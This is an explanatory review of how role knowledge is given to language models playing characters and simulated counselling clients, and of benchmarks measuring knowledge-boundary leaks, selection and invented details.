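# Role knowledge in language-model dialogue: how far its use can be controlled

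## What is role knowledge, and how is it given to a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people know it as an assistant that answers in its own name, but given a suitable description it can also speak as Socrates, a shopkeeper in a video game, or a patient on whom a student can practise. The person or function it speaks as is its *role*. *Role knowledge* is the facts and memories that belong to that role, along with the limits of what the role knows. These limits are easy to forget, but a model plays Socrates badly if it explains the telephone, even accurately.

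Where the knowledge comes from depends on the role. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing agents, distinguishes three kinds of role: groups (a mathematician, an extrovert), well-known characters, and individuals whose details come from their own data. A model has already learned a good deal about mathematicians and Socrates from its training text. The knowledge it learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, is its *parametric knowledge*. According to another survey, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), most developers write the persona into the model's instructions, which elicits the parametric knowledge that fits it. A model has little parametric knowledge of a private individual, so somebody has to supply the facts. Knowledge that reaches the model from outside for a conversation,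 usually as text, is *injected knowledge*.

Take an invented smoker, Dana. A model plays her so that a trainee counsellor can practise, which makes her a *simulated client*. The written description of her that the model receives, her *profile*, holds four facts:

- She works nights.
- She wants to quit for her daughter.
- Smoking calms her.
- Her father died of lung cancer, which she will tell only once she trusts the counsellor.

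No training text contains Dana, so all four facts are injected. But the model also learned about shift work, grief and the pharmacology of nicotine in training. Dana would know something about the first two and probably very little about the third. A role's *knowledge boundary* separates what the role could know from what it could not. The model has knowledge on both sides of Dana's boundary, and the profile does not define where that boundary lies.

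### What the model takes in

To understand how a language model is given role knowledge, it helps to know how the model writes text, which *Large language models for mental health* (Triantafyllopoulos, Terhorst and colleagues, 2024) explains for clinicians. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes a reply one token at a time. At each step, a neural network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks a likely token and adds it to the input for the next step.

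The model has only that input and its weights to work from. The input consists of the *prompt* (the developer's instructions and any background they include), the conversation so far, and the part of the reply already written. Its maximum length is the *context window*, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues put at 128,000 tokens for Llama-3 and up to 200,000 for most models of the time. Dana's four facts take up a few dozen tokens. Years of therapy notes may not fit, and even if they do, a longer input takes more computation to process.

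Developers can get around the limit in two ways. *Retrieval* stores the text outside the model, searches it when a question arrives, and copies the best matches into the prompt. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights.

### Four routes

The simplest way to give a model role knowledge is to put a profile in the prompt. Chen and colleagues divide a profile's contents into descriptions (background, personality, catchphrases) and demonstrations, which are samples of how the person talks or behaves. A profile needs no training and works immediately for a new role. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, provide a format that suits a smoker like Dana. They extracted 83 profiles from conversations between real smokers and a counselling chatbot. Each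 has four fields, for the client's general background, motivations for change, barriers against change, and steps the client might consider. Dana's night work would go under background, her daughter under motivations, and the calming effect under barriers. Her father's death could go under background or motivations, but neither field has a place to record that she mentions it only once she trusts you.

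Retrieved memories are the second route. A *memory* here is a stored record of an earlier event or conversation. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write the process as

y = M(x, R(x, K); θ)

where x is the input, K the outside store, R the search that fetches the relevant parts of K, θ the weights, which stay as they were, and y the output. The search ranks passages by their bearing on the question. Whether the role ought to have a passage is a separate matter, and an ordinary search does not check it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, give an example from Sherlock Holmes. If every character draws on one store made from the whole book, Inspector Lestrade can confirm a deduction that Holmes made at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere. The deduction is correct, and it is relevant to the question.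 He just wasn't there. Dana has the same trouble in a milder form, because a question about illness in the family will fetch her father's death whether the session is two minutes old or two months.

In games and social simulations, the model also receives a third kind of text, a record of the current scene. The software tracks who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character understands, and it passes this record to a model that speaks for one character at a time. The model therefore receives more information than its character has, as Zhang (2026) points out in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In the paper's opening example, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't understand Spanish. When a companion asks the character what the mechanics said, the character's reply mentions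 a mirror in the warehouse.

The last route, fine-tuning on the role's material, puts the knowledge into the weights. Chen and colleagues list two kinds of training data: raw text, such as books and encyclopedias, and conversations in the role's voice. Song and colleagues count fine-tuning as injection too, and they describe a variant that needs less compute, in which a small add-on module learns the new knowledge while the original weights stay frozen. Each new role needs its own training run, and the model may lose some of its earlier abilities. It is also hard to tell what the model has learned. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that training on question-and-answer pairs can mix learning facts with learning an answer format. In role-play, fine-tuning also makes it harder to withhold knowledge for part of a session. A developer can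 leave the line about Dana's father out of the prompt for the first ten minutes, but a model trained on that information can use it from the start.

Real systems combine the routes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From LLM to Conversational Agent*, built a property consultant for online chat with a profile in its prompt, a running scratchpad of facts from the conversation, and retrieved examples of good answers. They then fine-tuned a model on 848 scenes in this format. Some scenes taught the agent not to do things outside a sales agent's job, such as writing Python or giving out recipes, which they call "role hallucination". Others taught it to admit when it had looked up a fact and not found it. So by January 2024 at least one commercial team had concluded that supplying a role's knowledge was not enough, and that the role's limits had to be taught separately.

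### Why injection is not control

Early neural chatbots that learned only from conversations tended to give replies that would fit any conversation. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, trained models to condition on short profiles of the speakers, which made the replies more specific. Tuan, Wei and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Injection into Dialogue Generation via Language Models*, addressed the same problem for cases where no profile is available. Their model first guesses a plausible piece of background and then bases its reply on that guess, which is an unusual sense of "injection" by today's usage. With only a little profile information, it picked the true next reply from twenty candidates 64.9% of the time, a modest gain over the 62.5% for a model trained on dialogue alone. Models of particular characters followed in 2023. Chen and colleagues list Character-LLM,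 with nine characters, ChatHaruhi, with 32, and CharacterGLM, with 250. A year later, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues described prompting and retrieval as partial solutions to the problem of controlling what a model says to a patient.

Early researchers had little reason to care whether a model could hold knowledge back. The people who wrote the 2018 dialogues were told to get to know each other, so a model did well when it revealed facts from its profile. Much the same is true of the chemistry and finance assistants in Song and colleagues' survey, since an engineer who wants a chemistry assistant would seldom ask it to withhold what it knows about a reaction. The survey compares injection methods by training cost, speed, retrieval quality and the risk of forgetting.

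What injection does can be stated exactly. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, define role-play as drawing a reply from a probability distribution, given a long-term memory (the facets of the persona) and a short-term memory (the latest turns of dialogue). In simpler notation, the model samples from

p(reply | profile, dialogue)

and since it writes token by token, with w₁, w₂ and so on for the tokens, this is a product:

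p(w₁ | profile, dialogue) × p(w₂ | profile, dialogue, w₁) × …

The profile is a condition in every factor, always to the right of the bar, so it can only make some continuations more probable and others less. Nothing in the formula marks a fact as "know this but do not say it". A developer can write those words into the profile, and models that have learned to follow instructions will often comply. But the words are also part of the condition, so they only shift the probabilities, by an amount that depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the prompt.

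As a made-up example, the chance that Dana mentions a father with lung cancer in a given reply might be one in a thousand without the fourth fact. With the fact in the prompt, it might be one in five, because the conversation is about smoking and the fact is vivid. Even if an instruction to wait reduced the chance to one in fifty, the chance of at least one premature mention in a session of thirty replies would still be about 45%, assuming each reply carries that risk independently.

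Models leak even without random sampling. Zhang ran his open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with sampling switched off, so that the program always took the most probable token, and they still used what their characters could not have heard or understood. When he turned random sampling back on for four of them, his measure of leaking moved by at most four percentage points. If the most probable reply contains the secret, removing the randomness only makes the model reveal it every time. Models can also leak even when they recognize what a character wouldn't know. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *CHARM* that models often answer correctly when asked outright whether a character would know a fact, and then, in a separate question, supply that fact in the character's name. Five of the six proprietary models in Zhang's study rarely leaked, so the right probabilities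 are attainable, but injection does not guarantee them.

Builders of simulated clients have also run into this problem. Zhu and colleagues observed that when the whole profile is in the prompt from the beginning, it is hard to control what the model outputs at each turn. There are two obvious ways to address this. In *gating*, a program outside the model selects which facts enter the prompt at each turn. *Activation steering* adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text.

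### One good reply and four bad ones

Suppose that two minutes into the session, the counsellor asks Dana when she smokes most. The prompt includes a scene record with the counsellor's private note to offer nicotine patches later. Dana has not seen the note.

| Dana's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "At work, mostly. I'm on nights, and a cigarette calms me down." | Good. It uses two facts that bear on the question and leaves her father out. |
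| "Same as anyone, I suppose. With my morning coffee, then in the evening." | A relevant fact ignored. This could be any smoker, and it fits badly with night work. |
| "On my night shifts. Stupid, I know, when lung cancer killed my father." | A fact told too soon, or *premature disclosure*. |
| "On nights. But I don't want those patches you're going to offer me." | A fact Dana could not know, which is a *leak*. |
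| "On nights. It got a lot worse after my divorce." | A fact invented. The profile has no divorce in it, so this is an *ungrounded statement*. |

The second and third bad replies both reveal something Dana should have withheld, but they need different treatment. Dana must never use the private note, whereas her father's death is hers to tell, and a Dana who never mentions it, however well the counsellor does, is also a failure. A filter that removes whatever the role cannot know would remove the mention of the patches but leave in her father's death, because Dana knows about it.

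Wang and colleagues score four abilities that partly cover these cases. *Anchoring* is keeping to the supplied persona instead of the model's habits from training, *selecting* is finding the facts that the conversation calls for, *bounding* is staying inside the knowledge boundary, and *enacting* is turning the result into natural speech. The generic smoker is a failure of selecting, and the patches are a failure of bounding. The divorce is perhaps a failure of anchoring, though the fit is loose. The father doesn't match any of the four well. Their benchmark comes from novels, where the typical forbidden fact is a spoiler from a later chapter, and none of its eight scores measures a concern that comes from counselling, which is whether a character told something true before the listener had earned it.

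Invention is the hardest of the four to judge. A profile of four facts cannot cover an hour of talk, and a client who answered "I don't know" to every question outside it would be useless to a trainee. Even the good reply adds a detail, since the profile doesn't say that Dana smokes at work. That detail is harmless, but the invented divorce could lead a counsellor to spend the next twenty minutes on a marriage that never existed. Anyone who counts ungrounded statements has to set a threshold somewhere between these two cases, and counts made with different thresholds are hard to compare.

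Making Dana say almost nothing is an easy way to avoid three of the four bad replies, so a count of leaks means little without a second measure. Zhang uses *permitted use*, the share of replies that use what was said, counting only scenes where the character could hear and understand it. For Dana, it would be how often she mentions her night shifts when somebody asks about her day.

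## Does the model draw on the role's knowledge or on its own?

When a model speaks as Dana, a fluent reply can come from the four facts in its prompt or from what it learned in training. If the counsellor asks what a cigarette does for her and Dana says it calms her down, the model may have drawn on the profile, but plenty of smokers in the training text say the same thing. To tell which source the model used, researchers need a definition of faithfulness to a profile and tests in which the profile and the model's own knowledge lead to different replies.

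### What faithfulness to a profile requires

Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, break a profile into single statements and treat each one as a constraint on the reply. A statement that is relevant to the question is an *active* constraint, and the reply has to bear it out, which in practice means using it. An irrelevant statement is a *passive* constraint, and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it. In one reply they examined, Alice, an invented character who is an introverted guitarist, failed in both ways. She left out where she plays her music, which the question called for, and she said something that doesn't fit an introvert.

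The definition can be turned into a score. For each statement in the profile, compute

P(relevant) × P(reply bears it out) + P(irrelevant) × P(reply does not contradict it)

and add up the results. Peng and Shang estimate these probabilities with two small classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4. They then subtract what a reply would score if it neither used nor contradicted anything. The remainder is roughly the number of relevant statements that the reply uses, minus the number of irrelevant ones that it contradicts.

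Suppose the counsellor asks Dana when she smokes most. Her night work and the calming effect are relevant, her daughter and her father are not, and for simplicity every probability is 0 or 1. If Dana says that she smokes at work, on nights, because it calms her down, she scores 2. A generic reply, such as that she smokes most with her morning coffee, scores 0, as it should. If Dana gives the first reply and adds that lung cancer killed her father, she still scores 2, because her father's death is a passive constraint here and mentioning it contradicts nothing. Inventing a divorce doesn't lower the score either, since no line of the profile rules it out. The score therefore detects facts that a reply ignores or contradicts, but it doesn't detect facts told too soon and misses most inventions.

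Peng and Shang came across a related gap themselves. When a user asked their Spartacus for books on the programming language C++, he recommended some in an experienced warrior's tone. After they added a line to the profile saying that Spartacus has no idea of modern technology and retrained the model, he declined. They regard both replies as faithful, each to its own profile, and remark that some users may enjoy an ancient figure who can talk about modern things. That is reasonable, but it makes whoever writes the profile responsible for setting all the limits of the character's knowledge, and people seldom list what a person doesn't know.

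Famous characters add a further difficulty because the model's own knowledge overlaps with the profile. Peng and Shang gave GPT-4 only the name of Martin Luther King, and its replies still scored 15.1 against a 599-statement profile drawn from Wikipedia. With only the name Voldemort, it scored −2.0 against 201 statements, so its replies contradicted more of the profile than they used. Those scores are for 2024 models, but the testing problem remains. When a model with King's full profile answers well as King, the answer alone doesn't show that the model needed the profile.

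### Separating the two with small edits

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the reply changes as it should. Their evaluation framework, MREval, gives two scores for each of four abilities: anchoring, selecting, bounding and enacting. The accompanying benchmark, MRBench, uses dialogues from ten English and six Chinese novels. Each dialogue stops just before the character speaks. The benchmark has 200 items per ability in each language.

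The test for anchoring replaces the names in both the profile and the dialogue with aliases and removes references that would identify the book. A model that plays Tom Sawyer from his profile should behave much the same when he has another name, but its replies should change if it was relying on what it learned about him in training. One score compares the replies with and without the real names, and the other compares the anonymous reply with what the character says in the novel.

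To test selecting, Wang and colleagues keep the dialogue fixed and change the profile. In one version they delete its *facets*, their term for the parts that describe how the character behaves in a particular kind of situation, and in another they invert them. If the reply is the same whether the profile describes Tom as a boy who talks others into doing his chores or as the opposite, the model wasn't using that part of the profile.

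The bounding test keeps the profile and earlier dialogue and rewrites only the other speaker's last line, to ask about a later event in the plot or something outside the character's world. One score records whether the reply avoids the forbidden answer. The other rates how the character handles the question, with high marks for admitting uncertainty, declining, or guessing from what the character knows, and low marks for confident invention. Enacting is tested without a separate edit, by scoring replies from the other tests again for coherence and naturalness. A reply can fail the enacting test in fairly crude ways. For example, when Ben Rogers begged to paint the fence, GLM-4-9B-Chat, given an ordinary profile, had Tom smile, "breaking character", and say yes.

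Wang and colleagues tested twelve models. For nine of them, they report results with an ordinary profile, which is a narrative summary of the character. For the other three, including GPT-5.2, they report results only with MRPrompt, a more elaborate prompt they designed. The table shows scores out of 10 for two model families with the ordinary profile. The smallest model's row gives the average of its reported scores.

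| Model | Anchoring | Selecting | Bounding | Enacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.08 | 7.35 | 7.30 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.07 | 8.42 | 7.84 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.31 | 8.41 | 7.89 | 7.73 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 8.06 | 8.35 | 7.67 | 7.36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.31 | 8.60 | 7.87 | 7.65 |

They interpret the results as showing that anchoring and fluent expression improve with model size more readily than selecting and bounding do. The step from Qwen3-8B to the much larger Qwen3-Max fits this well, because anchoring and enacting gain about a quarter of a point each while the other two hardly change. The rest of the table fits less well. Selecting gains as much as anchoring between the two GLM models and slightly more between the two small Qwen models, so only bounding lags in every comparison.

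Even that lag is partly a product of the scoring. GPT-4.1-mini rates every reply from 1 to 10, and Wang and colleagues then fit a straight line, one for each score and language, that converts its ratings to the scale of a human rater who had scored 50 of the same replies. For the handling of out-of-scope questions in English, the line is

converted score = 5.016 + 0.277 × judge's rating

so the converted score always lands between 5.3 and 7.8, however well or badly the model does. A fitted line flattens when the two raters agree poorly, and this is the score on which they agreed least (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In the unconverted ratings, bounding rises by 1.27 points from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B and anchoring by 1.34, which is hardly a difference. I would not conclude from these data that boundary control fails to improve with scale.

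The evidence that this score is low is stronger. Before conversion, Qwen3-8B's rating for handling an out-of-scope question in English is 5.84, while its other fifteen ratings are all at least 8. Yet it almost never gives the forbidden answer (9.83). Judging by the scoring rules, it most likely makes something up instead. The smallest model also does well at avoiding forbidden answers, perhaps because a model of that size hasn't learned the plot.

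A reply that reads well is also poor evidence that the character kept within bounds. Across individual items, enacting correlates only weakly with bounding (0.11 in English and 0.14 in Chinese) and more strongly with anchoring (0.35 and 0.39).

These results all come from single replies rather than conversations, with one run per model. The only human rater had also helped design the scoring rules. Differences of a few hundredths of a point are therefore meaningless, and even the larger ones need to be replicated.

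### Recognizing a boundary and keeping to it

Research on what a character cannot know took shape in 2024. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a *cross-universe* error, a character knows about another fictional world, as when Hiccup, the young dragon rider, answers questions about Hogwarts. In a *temporal* error, the knowledge comes from the wrong time, as when Harry Potter discusses the Patronus charm in his first year at school. The temporal case is awkward because Harry does learn about the charm, but only later. *TimeChara* (2024) is a benchmark for this problem, with 10,895 test items about characters fixed at one moment in their story. Even GPT-4o, then a leading model, made frequent errors on it.

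Such tests show that a model gave a character too much knowledge, but not whether it failed to recognize the limits of what the character would know or recognized them and answered anyway. These failures need different remedies. Han and colleagues' CHARM benchmark distinguishes between them. It has 40 real and fictional characters, eight from each of five regions: the English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia.

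Han and colleagues tell the model that it is Shakespeare and ask whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of a television drama. The right answer is no. In a separate run, they ask who taught Beth Harmon to play chess and offer five options. One is true (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three are false, and the last is "I cannot answer that question", which Shakespeare should choose. For the temporal items, they do the same with modern concepts, asking whether Shakespeare knows what a smartphone is and what he does when its battery dies.

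Pairing the two answers gives four outcomes:

| | Abstains from the concrete question | Answers it |
|---|---|---|
| **Denies knowing the thing** | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| **Claims to know the thing** | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

Both outcomes in the right-hand column are errors. A *recognition failure* means the model misidentified the character's limits, while a *compliance gap* means it identified them correctly but didn't act on them. The results for all six models, in percent, are as follows.

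| Model | Abstains | Compliance gap | Recognition failure | Recognizes the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 64.4 | 33.6 | 2.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 24.7 | 15.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 86.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.1 | 37.4 | 21.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5 | 52.0 | 10.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 72.1 | 8.9 | 91.3 |

GPT-5.5 answered about 55% of the items on which it should have abstained, and in roughly nine out of ten of those cases it had denied knowing the thing when asked directly. That proportion was higher for Gemini-3.5-Flash, though it made fewer errors overall. The recognition and abstention rates shouldn't be subtracted from each other, because recognition was measured on 680 questions and abstention on a different set of 1,332.

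#### Where the answers come from

A compliance gap could be a lucky guess, so Han and colleagues check whether the model had the fact. They count the cross-universe cases in which it denied knowing the person and then picked the true option. For each of these, they ask the question again with the model playing Beth Harmon. If the model also names Mr. Shaibel in this role, they count the case as a *parametric override*, meaning that the fact was in the weights and the role did not keep it out of the reply. The override rate is the share of cases that pass this last check.

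Gemini-3.5-Flash passed it in all 388 cases and GPT-5.5 in 510 of 519 (98.3%). When the researchers asked the questions without a role, Gemini-3.5-Flash was right 99.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 95.6%. So these models had the knowledge and used it while playing someone who was supposed to lack it.

GPT-4o's rate of 78.3% is similar, but it is based on only 60 of about 571 cross-universe gaps, the ones where GPT-4o picked the true option. In the other 511 or so, it picked a false one. Random choice among the four options other than abstention would have picked the true one about a quarter of the time, but GPT-4o picked it about a tenth of the time. It seems to have avoided the fact and made something up, perhaps guessing what suited the character. In the terms used for Dana, GPT-5.5 mostly leaks and GPT-4o mostly invents, and the compliance gap counts both.

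#### How far to trust the gap

The wording of the test probably inflates the gap. The prompt tells the model both to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say. For a question about Beth Harmon, these instructions conflict because the correct answer in the ordinary sense is Mr. Shaibel, and a model that gives that answer is still following the first instruction.

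GPT-5.5's results support the same conclusion. Its compliance gap is 87.8% on cross-universe items and 4.5% on temporal ones. It recognized the boundary on 643 of the 732 cross-universe items, and a gap of 87.8% also comes to 643 items, so it seems never to have abstained when it recognized the boundary. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. That may be right, but in their printed examples the two kinds of question also differ in form. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" is a trivia question, while the smartphone question asks what *you* do when your battery dies and has no answer to look up. A model that separates questions about the character it is playing from general-knowledge questions would produce the same difference between the two gaps.

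Multiple choice is also very different from conversation, where a model playing Shakespeare can reply "I know no such lady" instead of choosing from five options. In Zhang's tests, models wrote free replies as characters who must not use what they couldn't hear, and most of the proprietary models rarely leaked that information. Those tests concern facts in the prompt, so they don't contradict CHARM, but they are a reason not to read GPT-5.5's 50.3% as a rate of leaks in ordinary use.

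Han and colleagues asked the two questions in separate runs, but they also tried asking GPT-4o both in the same conversation on the cross-universe items, first whether the character knows the person and then the concrete question. Abstention rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They interpret this result cautiously, because a model that has just written "No" may abstain merely to stay consistent with itself. That is a fair concern for measurement, but it matters less to someone building a role-play system, since a character who has said that he doesn't know Beth Harmon ought to stay consistent. The result does show that GPT-4o could abstain on most of these questions. The knowledge it showed in one run had little effect in another, where nothing in the text brought it up.

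Two features of the design limit how the percentages can be interpreted. The right answer to every recognition question is no, and the right response to every concrete question is to abstain, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. CHARM doesn't measure whether a model uses knowledge when it is permitted to. The cross-universe part also has only 80 recognition questions for 732 concrete ones, so a single wrong recognition answer can move about nine items from one row of the two-by-two table to the other.

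The regional comparison is suggestive at best. Averaged over the six models, the compliance gap is 58.5% for Spain and 50.2% for the English-speaking countries, compared with 38.9% for South Korea. This would make sense if models' strongest knowledge is the hardest for them to withhold. But the models differ a great deal, and Han and colleagues treat the pattern as a broad tendency.

### Mistakes inside and outside the character's knowledge

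A model playing a role can also make errors about things the character does know. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors in LLM Role-Playing*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) use RoleKE-Bench to test for errors about both what a character knows and what it doesn't. They took 495 true memories of nine well-known characters from Wikipedia and made two false versions of each, giving 990 leading questions.

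One version of the test contains an error that the character could correct. Beethoven learned the violin and viola from a relative, Franz Rovantini, but the question asks whether he remembers being taught by his friend Karl Amenda. The other version mentions something the character could never have heard of. For example, it asks Martin Luther King whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. A model playing King well would deny this and also wonder who van Rossum is. A small Llama model replied that he was not the son of "Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language". The denial was correct, but the model failed the test because it treated the name and the language as things King knew.

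None of the 21 models got more than 65% right on either type of question. GPT-4o got 44.2% right on errors within the character's knowledge and 52.2% on those beyond it. Models may do worse on the facts the character knows because those errors are harder to notice. A question with Amenda in place of Rovantini looks almost exactly like a true one, while Python in a question to King stands out. Zhang and colleagues found support for this in a small Llama model, whose internal representations of true questions and slightly altered ones largely overlapped. Some of the failure may have little to do with role-play, because any chatbot is inclined to agree with a leading question.

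The most useful result comes from a follow-up test in which three models received extra help, either three passages retrieved from the character's Wikipedia article or four worked examples of how to respond to such questions. The table shows the percentage of correct replies.

| Model | Known: no help | Known: passages | Known: examples | Unknown: no help | Unknown: passages | Unknown: examples |
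|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 47.1 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 28.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 27.0 | 49.5 | 28.1 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2-7b | 14.8 | 46.1 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 41.0 | 62.0 |

Passages about the character's life add 22 to 31 points on errors within his knowledge but only 3 to 11 on errors beyond it. The examples add 21 to 36 points on errors beyond his knowledge and almost nothing on errors within it. This makes sense because an article about King can include who his father was but doesn't mention that he had never heard of Python. The examples contain no facts about the question, but they show the model how to express ignorance.

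Chen and colleagues had already noted that role-play reverses the usual remedy for a model's false statements, which is to supply more outside knowledge. A character asked about a topic beyond his world should show ignorance or decline to answer, and more knowledge doesn't teach the model to do that. RoleKE-Bench measures this problem, but the three models in this comparison are now old, and a stronger model may need fewer examples.

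Retrieval doesn't always help even with facts the character should know. With the passages in its prompt, the Llama model playing Beethoven still named Ignaz Schuppanzigh, not Rovantini, as the violin teacher of his early years, and did not correct the false claim about Amenda. Combining the two kinds of help doesn't always improve results either. Together they raised GPT-3.5 to 64.0% on known errors, but Qwen2-7b did worse with both (34.3%) than with the passages alone.

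### Why a profile does not replace what the model knows

A model playing Shakespeare has the same access to the facts about Mr. Shaibel as a model playing no role, and only the text of the prompt can keep it from using them. In CHARM, the whole profile is "William Shakespeare, a renowned English playwright and poet", which gives no dates and doesn't mention television.

The models nevertheless recognized most of the boundaries, which required parametric knowledge. To work out that Shakespeare has never heard of Beth Harmon, a model has to know when he lived and who she is. It therefore finds the boundary using the same knowledge that leaks into its answers, and without that knowledge it would play Shakespeare worse because it couldn't tell what he wouldn't know. A model also needs parametric knowledge to select relevant facts about a role. For example, it has to know something about night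 work to see that Dana's shifts bear on a question about sleep.

A longer profile therefore solves only part of the problem. It can correct the model about the particular person, as the Wikipedia passages did on some of the questions in RoleKE-Bench, and it can state a limit outright, as Peng and Shang did for Spartacus, but it can't list everything the person doesn't know. For Dana the risk is smaller in one respect, because the model has no stored biography of her that could override the profile. But it has learned a great deal about nicotine from its training data. If the counsellor asks why the cravings are worst in the morning, the model can explain overnight withdrawal and receptor sensitivity in Dana's voice, and none of her four facts contradicts that explanation.

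## Does a character keep to what it could see and hear?

The counsellor's private note about nicotine patches is a clearer case than Dana's knowledge of pharmacology. The note is in the prompt, and the prompt can state that Dana has not read it, so the model has the information it needs to keep the patches out of her replies.

Zhang tests whether models keep a character to what it could see and hear, using 480 short scenes like those a game or social simulation might produce. The study is a single preprint from October 2026, so its numbers need independent replication, but its design addresses a problem with simply counting leaks.

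### Counting leaks with twin scenes

A model can name a hidden fact by luck. In one scene, a companion asks Mira Sen, a volunteer in a fictional coastal district, what she has learned about an item and its location. The prompt includes Alex's line, "The glove is in the church", and a flag marking it as inaudible to Mira. If Mira suggests trying the church, the model may have used Alex's line, or it may have picked a church because small towns in stories tend to have one.

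Zhang therefore gives every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. The fact hidden in the scene that the model is reading is the *target*, and the fact hidden in the twin is the *foil*. A reply uses a fact if it names the object or the place. Each reply then scores

D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I(target) is 1 if the reply uses the target and 0 if it doesn't, and I(foil) does the same for the foil. The average of D is the *net use*, in percentage points. It reaches 100 when every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's.

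To see why guesses cancel, suppose the model draws on Alex's line in a share u of its replies. In the rest it guesses, and since it isn't using the line, it guesses in the same way in both versions. It names the glove or the church with probability g and the broom or the stairwell with probability h. On average, then,

glove version: D = u + (1 − u)(g − h)

broom version: D = u + (1 − u)(h − g)

and the mean of the two is u, the share of replies that really use the hidden line. Here is a made-up case with 100 replies to each version. In 60 of them the model uses the line. In the other 40 it guesses, naming the church ten times, the stairwell twice and neither place 28 times.

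| Version | Replies naming glove or church | Replies naming broom or stairwell | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove in the church | 60 + 10 = 70 | 2 | 68 |
| Broom in the stairwell | 10 | 60 + 2 = 62 | 52 |
| Mean | | | 60 |

Counting every reply that names the hidden fact would have given 66. The correction works only in aggregate, so nobody can tell whether a single reply that mentions the church was a leak or a guess.

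A program scores the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Its scores for the target matched human annotators' in 773 of 782 replies. It would miss a vaguer hint, such as Mira suggesting that they look somewhere with pews.

Mira's scene was unambiguous. When Zhang asked Qwen3.5-9B, out of character, whether Mira had heard the utterance, the model answered no. As Mira, it replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and added that he hadn't been speaking to her directly. The model thus leaked the fact and made up an explanation of how Mira had overheard it. It did the same in the twin scene with the broom and the stairwell.

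### Speech a character cannot hear or understand

The first of the paper's three studies uses three characters from a role-playing game. In each scene, one character is present when somebody speaks, and a companion who missed the speech asks about it. The prompt contains a description of the character (the character sheet) and a record of the scene in JSON, a structured text format. The speech is either in a language missing from the character's list (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English but flagged as inaudible.

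Across 11 open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand (95% interval 64.9 to 68.5) and 72.2 points for speech it could not hear (69.0 to 75.5). Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, the target appeared in 0.3% of replies. A typical leak is Gemma-4-31B's summary of a remark its character could not hear: "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer."

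Net use for the foreign speech depended heavily on the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and about 50 when the companion asked whether the character had caught it or what to do next. Asking for the content invites a leak, but the models also leaked in about half of their replies when asked only whether the character had caught the speech, which she could have answered with no.

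Misreading the scene record explains little of this. In a separate run, Zhang showed each model the same record and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the foreign languages, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in 87% to 100% of scenes. In the scenes they read correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than overall. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered every time that the character understood. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the audibility flag, so reading errors account for part of their leaks of unheard speech. Some replies state the limit on the character's knowledge and then violate it. In one, the character says he can't understand a word, then continues, "Something about the parking lot, though."

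This is the same compliance gap as in CHARM, except that the forbidden fact is now in the prompt. In CHARM, the answer to every recognition question is no, but in Zhang's second study, half of the questions concern events that the character *can* perceive. The four models for which the paper gives full counts answered about 98% of 6,144 recognition questions correctly, yet three of them still leaked heavily.

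The prompts behind the 72.2 and 66.7 stated the two boundaries differently, so these figures don't establish that hearing is a harder boundary than language. The model had to work out from a list of languages that the character doesn't understand Spanish, but a flag told it directly whether the character could hear. With equivalent flags and the same neutral scene description, unheard speech leaked 27.1 points more than foreign speech. When the scene description narrated that the character could not hear, instead of leaving this to the flag, net use for unheard speech fell by 25.8 points and the order reversed. The way a prompt expresses a boundary can therefore affect leakage about as much as the type of boundary does.

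### Hidden actions, private messages and where characters search

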